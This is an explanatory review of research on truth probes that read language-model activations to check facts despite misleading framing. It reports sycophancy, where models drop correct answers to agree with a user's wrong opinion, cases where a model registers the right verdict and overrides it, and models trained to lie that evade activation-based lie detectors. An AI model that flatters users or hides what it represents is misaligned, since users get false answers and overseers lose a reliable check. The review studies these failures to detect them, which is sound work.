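# Internal truth representations as a framing-robust signal for fact verification

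## Fact verification, framing and the parts of a language model

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a claim is true. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can attempt this when a user types in a claim and the model replies with a verdict. That verdict depends on how the user words the question as well as on the facts. Some researchers have therefore studied the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing the reply. True and false statements tend to produce different activation patterns, and a small classifier called a truth probe can learn to tell the patterns apart. If the patterns stayed the same when a change in wording changed the reply, a probe could check facts regardless of how the question was worded. It is still an open and contested question whether the patterns are that stable.

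### One claim, asked three ways

The claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile is false, because Giza is on the west bank. One user might ask neutrally whether the Sphinx stands east of the river. A second might say "I believe this is true" and then ask the same question. A third might ask which other monuments stand near the Sphinx on the east bank, which assumes the claim is true. A reliable verifier would reject the claim in all three cases, because the framing does not affect whether it is true.

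In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested a graded version of this on roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, including one about the Sphinx. Each claim had five queries, ranging from a neutral one to a demand for a report confirming the claim. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, also one of the models tested, judged whether each reply agreed with the claim. The table shows the percentage of correct replies for three models released in 2025, with their reasoning modes on.

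| Query | Gemini 2.5 Pro, false claims | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true claims | GPT-5 Mini, false claims | GPT-OSS 20B, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 84.0 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Tentative belief | 79.2 | 84.0 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| Claim taken as established | 76.4 | 86.1 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Request for a supporting article | 70.3 | 88.9 | 61.4 | 50.2 |
| Demand for a supporting report | 58.8 | 91.4 | 63.3 | 29.6 |

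With stronger wording, Gemini's accuracy rises on true claims and falls on false ones. The wording therefore makes the model more likely to agree with a claim, rather than worse at facts across the board. The last two rows ask for a piece of writing, so a model that supplies one may be following an instruction rather than changing its verdict. The first three rows are a cleaner test, and the drop there is 8 to 15 points.

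### Framing and sycophancy

Framing is anything in the prompt that changes how a claim is presented but not whether it is true, such as a stated belief, a presupposition or an instruction. A neutral prompt asks the same question without an opinion or presupposition, and serves as the baseline. Sycophancy is a narrower term that means moving the answer towards what the user has said they believe. It matters for fact verification when that belief is false.

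Not every change of mind is sycophancy, of course. A model that revises its answer because the user has supplied a new document is doing what it should. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, get around this by keeping all the content fixed and flipping only the user's stance. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

S = log₁₀ [ P(answer A | user leans towards A) / P(answer A | user leans away from A) ]

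A score of 0 means that the stance has no effect, and a score of 1 means a tenfold difference. On Reddit posts asking who was in the wrong in a quarrel, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. These quarrels have no official right answer, so the scores measure how easily a model is swayed rather than how often it is wrong. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) used questions with one checkable answer and found that all 14 open models tested were less accurate after a wrong opinion than after none. The wording "we think" lowered accuracy the most, although the paper acknowledges that "we" may make the models treat the task as continuing a scenario.

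The broadest recent measurement of framing in general is FramingQA, a benchmark published in September 2026. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, expanded 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics into 54,756 questions, and ran the text questions on nine open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In one legal case a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model must pick the legal category: "courts" is right, "consumer" is one of the wrong options. Framing enters at three nested levels:

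- At the root level the question itself names an option, as in "Is this a consumer question?"
- At the propositional level the question comes with a premise picked from the case to favour one option.
- At the global level the question has both, the slanted premise and the named option that it favours.

In the multiple-choice format, which allows a neutral question, the models scored 55–62% on the neutral version, 70–90% when the framing favoured the correct option and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Two models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, scored a point or two higher with the wrong framing than with none. Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model got every variant of a case right. In multiple choice, this happened in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases, and in the yes/no format it never happened for any of the nine models. A perfect run was unlikely in the yes/no format because each case produces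 more than fifty questions and the models averaged only 52–61% on them, not far above chance.

The effects of framing at different levels are not additive. With misleading framing, Mistral 7B scored 27.5% at the root level, 35.2% at the global level and 85.2% at the propositional level. Kim and colleagues infer that a slanted premise adds almost nothing when the question is also slanted. But in their published templates, the propositional questions pair the misleading premise with the name of the *correct* option, which may explain why the propositional score is so far above neutral. Under either explanation, the models followed the option named in the question. Some of the "wrong" options are also arguable, since a dispute with a shop is ordinarily a consumer matter. FramingQA is good evidence that framing changes models' answers, but weaker evidence that it does so for settled facts like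 the position of the Sphinx.

All these measurements cover only the model's text output. Kim and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to something other than missing knowledge, but answers alone cannot establish that. Seo and colleagues say the obvious next question is whether a model that has abandoned the correct answer still represents it internally.

### From tokens to text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then refines that vector. The layers do not replace it. Each one reads it and adds something:

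h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. A token's running vector is called its residual stream, and the value of that vector at any one layer is called an activation. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much a single layer or component contributed to the final scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this technique direct logit attribution.

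The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, through many attention heads that each copy information from some positions to others. So if "I believe this is true" changes the verdict, attention heads must have carried information from that phrase to the position where the verdict forms. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that some middle-layer heads do something very similar, attending disproportionately to the words in which a user expresses doubt.

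Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If the user's opinion comes after the claim, the activations on the claim's tokens are therefore exactly what they would be in the neutral prompt, and the opinion cannot affect a probe that reads them. Robustness to an opinion is a finding only when the probe reads at a position after the opinion.

At the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token (either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by probability), appends it to the text and runs again. The model gives a verdict of "false" when the token "false" has a high logit.

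### Four places to read a truth value

Everyone can see the model's written verdict, but it is the least informative reading, since the model writes "true" whether that answer was slightly or far more probable than the alternatives.

One step back is the logit margin, the score for "true" minus the score for "false" before any text appears. It keeps the strength of the preference as well as its direction. It also needs less access than one might think: many commercial interfaces expose the top 20 logits, according to Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*

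The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to define a truth margin for every layer, which is the correct token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. This margin can then be plotted against depth. The lens can be unreliable, though. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020, found that GPT-2's readings converged fairly steadily on the final answer, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that with BLOOM and OPT 125M the lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers.

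The last option is a probe, usually a linear classifier trained on activations from statements whose truth is known. Unlike the lens, it does not depend on the unembedding matrix, so it can detect a distinction that the output layer does not use. It requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples.

These readings can differ greatly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. Its logit margin still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the model chooses between two answer tokens, the choice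 depends only on the margin, and the margin depends only on the last layer's activation, so information about the truth can be lost at each step but not recovered at a later one.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Fedzechkina and colleagues, for example, could recover details of a picture that the question had not asked about. Testing whether the model uses the information requires activation patching, which involves running the model on two prompts, copying one activation from the first run into the second, and checking whether the answer changes. If one prompt is neutral and the other is framed, this can locate where in the model the framing affects the answer.

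### What could be happening inside

Suppose a model rejects a claim under a neutral prompt and accepts it under a misleading one. There are three broad possibilities.

A language model may never compute the correct verdict when a prompt is framed misleadingly. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and found that a preference for the correct option built up in the later layers on plain questions, but no strong preference for it formed when the prompt opened with a wrong opinion. If the model never computes the correct verdict under such framing, a probe on the framed prompt cannot detect it, and a verifier can only remove the framing and ask again.

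Alternatively, the model computes the verdict and later processing overrides it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) calls this "registered-but-overridden", as opposed to "blind agreement", and reports evidence for it in twelve open models. Probes are well suited to this case, but how much they add depends on whether the verdict reaches the logit margin. Villuri and colleagues point out that if it does, and only the cut-off between yes and no is misplaced, a single fitted number corrects the answer without a probe. A probe is useful when the verdict is in the activations but missing from the margin.

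A model's representation of truth may itself move during a conversation, which should worry probe-builders most. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a role play in which the model praises chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Answers on the topic of the conversation swapped sides along that direction, while answers to general questions stayed roughly where they had been. A probe using that direction would confidently mislabel true answers as false and false answers as true on the conversation's topic. Checking it against a few familiar facts would not expose the problem, because it would still classify those correctly.

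In principle, a probe's AUROC under misleading framing distinguishes the three cases. It should be about 0.5 if the verdict never formed, well above 0.5 if something overrode it, and below 0.5 if the representation flipped. In practice, a score of 0.5 could also mean that the representation has rotated, without reversing, to a direction the probe doesn't measure. The lens readings from Wang and colleagues are similarly ambiguous because a verdict stored along a direction that the unembedding matrix doesn't read out would look like one that never formed. The answer may also differ between a stated belief and a presupposition, or between a model with one billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

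## How a truth probe is trained and read

Researchers train a truth probe on a language model's activations for statements labelled true or false. The language model's weights stay fixed, and a linear probe learns only one direction in activation space.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) suggests that a system trained to predict text might develop such a direction because keeping track of truth helps with prediction. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to mention a past misconception than the text after "The Earth orbits the sun". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network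 first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false along a line. This is one possible way such a direction could form, and it has been shown mainly in a toy model.

### From labelled statements to a score

The training statements are usually plain. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and kept to facts that the models they tested, from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, had almost certainly learned. A probe's failure on an obscure claim could mean only that the model hadn't learned the fact.

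A truth probe might merely detect probable text, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Negation can reverse this. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country. To rule out this explanation, Marks and Tegmark also trained some probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did well on datasets where truth and probability were correlated but worse than chance on some datasets where they diverged, so the activations contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

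The next choice is which token and layer to read. Most researchers take the last token of the statement, often the full stop, because it is the only one that can attend to the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose the layer. They gave the model a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and then copied in activations, one position and layer at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The answer moved towards TRUE when they replaced activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the answer was already forming. The end of the statement is the natural place to look for its truth value, and they chose layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. *LUMOS* (2026) more simply tries every layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on held-out statements. Poulis,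 Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that no single layer is best for every kind of statement.

The researcher then centres the activations by subtracting the training set's average, which removes whatever all the statements have in common. If h is the activation for one statement, the linear probe that Poulis and colleagues use is

p(true) = sigmoid( w · (h − mean) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

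The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The probability is above 0.5 when this sum is positive and below 0.5 when it is negative. Logistic regression adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, and the resulting w is the truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark prefer a direction that needs no fitting at all:

θ = (average activation of true statements) − (average activation of false statements)

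Marks and Tegmark object that logistic regression optimises the separation of the two classes, which is a slightly different goal from finding the direction along which the model represents truth. If another feature varies in the data and its direction overlaps with that of truth, logistic regression tilts w away from the overlap. This can improve classification on the training data, but w then no longer points along the truth direction. When new statements come from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct for the overlap in a separate step, replacing θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. For other data they use θ unchanged.

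An example with invented numbers shows the procedure. Suppose each activation has two entries. The first tracks truth, and the second tracks how closely the things named in the sentence are associated. The first four rows of the table are the training set.

| Statement | True? | h | h − mean | θ · (h − mean) | p(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (2.5, 3.0) | (0.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
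| Tokyo is in Japan | yes | (2.5, 2.0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Chicago is in Canada | no | (1.0, 0.5) | (−1.0, −1.0) | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | no | (2.0, 0.5) | (0.0, −1.0) | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| *New:* Madrid is in Spain | yes | (2.4, 2.3) | (0.4, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| *New:* The Sphinx is east of the Nile | no | (1.5, 2.5) | (−0.5, 1.0) | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The true training statements average (2.5, 2.5) and the false ones (1.5, 0.5), so θ = (1, 2). The overall mean is (2, 1.5). The probe classifies all four training statements correctly, so the training scores would not have revealed a problem. It also classifies the new claim about Madrid correctly, but it assigns the false claim about the Sphinx an 82% probability of being true. The Sphinx and the Nile are closely associated, and θ weights association twice as heavily as truth because association rose with truth in the training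 data.

### Two early designs

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Their dataset had 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the vocabulary of one subject. Average accuracy was 71% on the best layer of Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% on the best layer of Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

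To check whether a network of that size was simply memorising its training data, they shuffled the labels at random. The network could then fit only 62.5% of them, compared with 86.4% of the real labels. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the main results almost exactly in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, with 82.8% on Llama 2 against the original 83.0%. They criticise the dataset because its false statements come from random substitution, which produces sentences like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", an error a language model would rarely make itself.

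The other early design does without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it contrast-consistent search. It takes a yes/no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two versions is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to 1. Training minimises

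loss = [ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all pairs. The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. On its own it would be satisfied by 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards a confident answer. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, for example, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probability of "Yes" is then the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85. Before training, Burns and colleagues centre the "Yes" versions and the "No" versions separately, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word comes last. The method also leaves open which end of the direction is "true", and in their evaluation they took whichever labelling scored higher.

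Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In an early test of framing, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the prefix barely affected most of the other models, so the evidence for robustness comes from a single model, which was misled by imitating wrong answers rather than by a user's opinion.

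Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried contrast-consistent search on LLaMA 30B with plain statements and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, regardless of truth. It had learned to detect the word "not", which the separate centring should have prevented. They argue that no adjustment of this kind fully solves the problem, because truth is not the only property that satisfies the loss. For example, the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to 1.

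### Why negation turned probes upside down

Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30B and trained it on affirmative sentences. It classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

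The probe in the invented example above has the same fault. "Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris and France are still closely associated, so it gets the activation (1.5, 2.5). "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but Paris and Japan have little association, so it gets (2.5, 0.5). The probe assigns the two statements probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 of being true, so it misclassifies both.

Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024 that has since become standard. They model the activation of a statement in topic set i as

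h = μᵢ + τ · t_G + τ · π · t_P

Here μᵢ is the average for the set, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they are negated. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, along which true and false statements swap sides when negated. The two vectors span a two-dimensional subspace.

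The formula shows when a probe will invert. A difference-of-means probe fitted only to affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. A true negated statement sits, after centring, at t_G − t_P. Its score is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the polarity-sensitive part is longer than the general part, the score is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. If the two are equally long, the probe is at chance on negated statements, and if the general part is longer, the probe works. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this, because the polarity-sensitive direction t_P then cancels out of the averages. In the invented example, θ becomes (1, 0) and the Sphinx claim drops from 0.82 to 0.38, correctly below one half.

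Poulis and colleagues tracked the directions t_G and t_P through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on their negations, meaning it almost always scored false negations above true ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers t_G dominated, and the probe generalised to negated sentences without any repair. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar rotation in LLaMA-2-13B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negation also depend on the language model, and more so than on the type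 of probe.

The repaired probe works well on simple statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's general direction on Qwen3-32B, using cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both, and got an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. Across 15 models, the median AUROC on 200 held-out statements was 0.96. At a threshold that accepted only 1% of false statements as true, though, the median probe recognised just half of the true ones.

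A single axis from "true" to "false" is a simplification. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate detectors for true and for false statements on 16 models and found that the two detectors' directions were not exact opposites.

### True statement or correct answer?

Some truth probes predict whether a statement in the prompt is true, while others predict whether the model's answer is correct. Poulis and colleagues call these two targets input truth and output correctness. Marks and Tegmark study only input truth.

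A change in framing should affect input-truth probes and correctness probes differently. Suppose a model rejects the Sphinx claim when asked neutrally but accepts it after the user endorses it. The claim is false both times, so a perfect input-truth probe gives the same reading. But the model's answer is correct the first time and wrong the second, so a perfect correctness probe gives different readings.

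Both can support a fact verifier. With a correctness probe, the verifier must also reverse the model's verdict whenever the probe predicts an error. This works only if the verdict is a plain true or false. For open questions, knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) goes a little further by testing whether a probe can identify wrong answers to questions the model sometimes gets right. It collects one standard answer and five randomly sampled answers to each question, and the probe must pick out the wrong standard answers for which at least one sample was correct. According to the paper, these labels describe which answers the model can reach, not what it knows.

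A probe can also predict the model's verdict. Long and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this kind on models told to answer truthfully or deceptively. On neutral prompts about easy facts, the truth of the claim and the model's verdict almost always agree, so a probe trained on such prompts could have learned either one. To tell which one it learned, researchers need prompts that make the model answer wrongly.

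A probe that performs well on one target may not perform well on another. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their OPT probes on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Accuracy was 56–64%, depending on the layer, and the probes labelled about 70% of the sentences true when only about half were. On the best layer, raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy from 64% to 71%. Servedio and colleagues likewise found that transfer to model-written text remains difficult.

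### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a probe and a model's answer conflict, it is tempting to conclude that the model "knows" the truth and is hiding it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this reading on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They trained a linear probe on the last layer to judge whether an answer to a question was correct, and compared it with the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. With GPT-J, the probe was more accurate on all three datasets:

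| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no search questions) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false assertions) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by confidence. If the model represented the truth internally but gave a different answer, the probe should be confidently right where the model is confidently wrong. They found a significant number of such cases only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain. In some of these, the model was confidently wrong and the probe was close to 50/50, so the probe's advantage came from better calibration. In others, the probe and the model did better on different questions, so a weighted average of the two could beat both.

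The comparison was also uneven, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because the probe was trained on many labelled examples while the model was given none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. They used a single prompt template per experiment and did not try to mislead the model.

Later researchers have mostly produced the disagreement on purpose, by pressuring the model or by instructing or training it to lie. This can yield the confident conflicts that Liu and colleagues rarely saw, such as Pandey's cases in which the model registers a verdict but overrides it. Controls have also improved. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks models whether one thing causes another, and takes the probe's reading and the yes/no answer from the same run. It keeps each question and its reversed twin together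 in either the training or the test data, and refits the probe with shuffled labels.

A probe that detects false answers with one cause may fail on those with another. *Did you lie?* trained 13 reasoning models to assert the opposite of what their written reasoning indicated they believed. When a prompt asked for the lie, lie detectors worked better on more capable models, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on lies instilled by training.

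### Information the model may not use

A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices from the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. Reversing his tips gives excellent forecasts, but he does not believe those forecasts or trade on them.

A fact verifier may not need the model to use the direction a probe finds, since it only needs an accurate signal that doesn't change with framing. But whether the model uses that direction matters for the claim that it had the right verdict and overrode it, and testing this requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the model's activations on false statements. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, with cities and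 their negations as training data, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33, although the two probes classified statements about equally well. The direction trained on probable text scored 0.70, although it predicts truth unreliably. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much its direction influences the model's answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined one probe of Bürger's type on Gemma 2 9B under an instruction to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's logit margin responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from this shared group changed the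 model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%.

In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, but the model's accuracy did not rise above its original 40%.

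## The layers at which a user's opinion changes the verdict

A probe reads the activation at one layer and one token. It may go wrong together with the verdict if a user's opinion has already altered that activation, and it cannot detect an answer that the model has not yet worked out at that point. Several groups have therefore looked for the layers where an opinion takes effect, mostly in open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters that answer multiple-choice questions. Their results for the same model range from about layer 12 to layer 32, largely because some measured the layer where the wrong answer becomes visible and others the layer where its cause first appears.

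### A wrong opinion ahead of the question

In a paper that first appeared in August 2025, Wang and colleagues gave seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The neutral prompt held only the question and an instruction to reply with one letter. The opinion prompt began with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which named one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

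These figures overstate how often the opinion displaced a correct answer, because they include questions the model would have got wrong anyway. A model that guessed at random would agree with the user 25% of the time. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter count, keeping only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and still answered correctly after the options were reordered. A wrong opinion changed the answer on 32.8% of those questions, even though the test tried all three wrong options on each question and counted the question if any one of them changed the answer.

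To find where the shift happens, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The lens gives a logit for each of the four letters, and they rescaled each logit into what they call a Decision Score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score of option x is

DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest of the four logits) / (highest of the four logits − lowest of the four logits)

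The most favoured option always scores 1 and the least favoured always scores 0. Here is an example for one layer, with invented numbers, in which the user has named B and the correct answer is C.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | DS(B), user's option | DS(C), correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| With opinion | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

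In the first ten layers of Llama, the correct option and the user's option had similar scores under both prompts. The scores separated between layers 16 and 19. The correct option scored higher under the neutral prompt, but under the opinion prompt the user's option scored higher and was dominant by about layer 19. In Qwen the shift came at layer 22.

### One shift or two?

Wang and colleagues also compared the two prompts with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

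KL = Σ P(x) · ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

P is the lens's probability distribution under the neutral prompt, and Q is its distribution under the opinion prompt. The divergence is 0 when they are identical. In Llama it stayed close to 0 through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only near the end, after the Decision Score had changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy has two stages, in which the model's preference between answers shifts and then a deeper change in its representations consolidates the shift.

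I doubt that the delay shows this, and a reader can check why with the table above.

Both measures come from the same lens readings, but only KL divergence depends on how confident those readings are. In the table, the correct option's score drops from 1 to 0.33, yet the KL divergence between the two rows is only 0.01, because all four options are still about equally probable. If every gap between the logits were ten times as wide, the Decision Scores would be the same, but the divergence would be 1.1. The lens's predictions usually become more confident with depth, so a single change of preference around layer 19 would appear in the Decision Score first and in the divergence some layers later.

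Wang and colleagues put Llama's peak divergence around layer 23 in one paragraph and at layer 32 in another, and the version they published at the AAAI conference in 2026 keeps both numbers. Layer 32 is likelier, because in a related experiment they report almost no divergence until about layer 24 and a maximum in the final layer. Layer 23 may be roughly where the rise begins.

The difference matters because Wang and colleagues chose to patch at the peak. Copying Llama's layer-32 activation from the neutral run into the opinion run cut agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. They take this as confirmation that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

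But Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, and little more than the unembedding step follows the last one, so a patch at layer 32 replaces one almost finished answer with another. The 47% fits this explanation because Llama agreed with users 46–49% of the time in ordinary, unpatched prompts where they described their own expertise. A shift that began at layer 5 would give the same patching result as one that began at layer 25. To find where the shift begins, researchers would need to patch one layer at a time and look for the first layer at which the swap makes a difference.

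### When the opinion arrives and when the answer forms

Chen and colleagues ran that experiment in September 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They analysed questions from 15 MMLU subjects in science, medicine and engineering that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt but switched to the user's wrong option under an opinion prompt. Every prompt ended with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token had to be the answer's letter.

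A neutral run and an opinion run differ both in whether the prompt contains an opinion and in which letter the model answers. A patch that restores the original letter could therefore be acting on the opinion or on the ordinary process of picking a letter. Chen and colleagues separated these possibilities with a label-swap control. In their example, the correct answer is helium, option D, but the model answers B, hydrogen, when the user says the answer is B. The control produces the same change from D to B without an opinion, by swapping the labels of helium and hydrogen so that B is correct.

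They then copied the last token's residual stream from the neutral run into each of the other runs, layer by layer, and measured

recovery = (Δ after patching − Δ before patching) / (Δ in the neutral run − Δ before patching)

where Δ is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one. Suppose Δ is 4 in the neutral run and −2 in the opinion run, and a patch brings it to 1. The recovery is then 3/6, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

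In the label-swap control, patching Llama had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. Chen and colleagues call this step answer retrieval, when an answer reaches the last token in a form that the output layer can turn into a letter. With an opinion in the prompt, patching began to have an effect at about layer 12. Something that pushes the model towards the wrong answer therefore reaches the last token about five layers before any answer does. Chen and colleagues call this earlier step opinion registration.

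The logit lens shows none of this between layers 12 and 16, because applying the unembedding matrix to the registered opinion doesn't yet favour any letter. This is why Wang and colleagues, who relied on the lens, saw the shift only from layer 16. They were right about when the shift becomes visible through the lens, but its cause occurs in earlier layers.

### The heads that carry the opinion

Only attention can carry an opinion from the user's words to the last token, so Chen and colleagues then patched individual attention heads. Heads from layer 17 onwards, the answer retrieval heads, had similar effects in the opinion runs and the label-swap control, with a correlation of 0.85. A few heads in earlier layers, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion.

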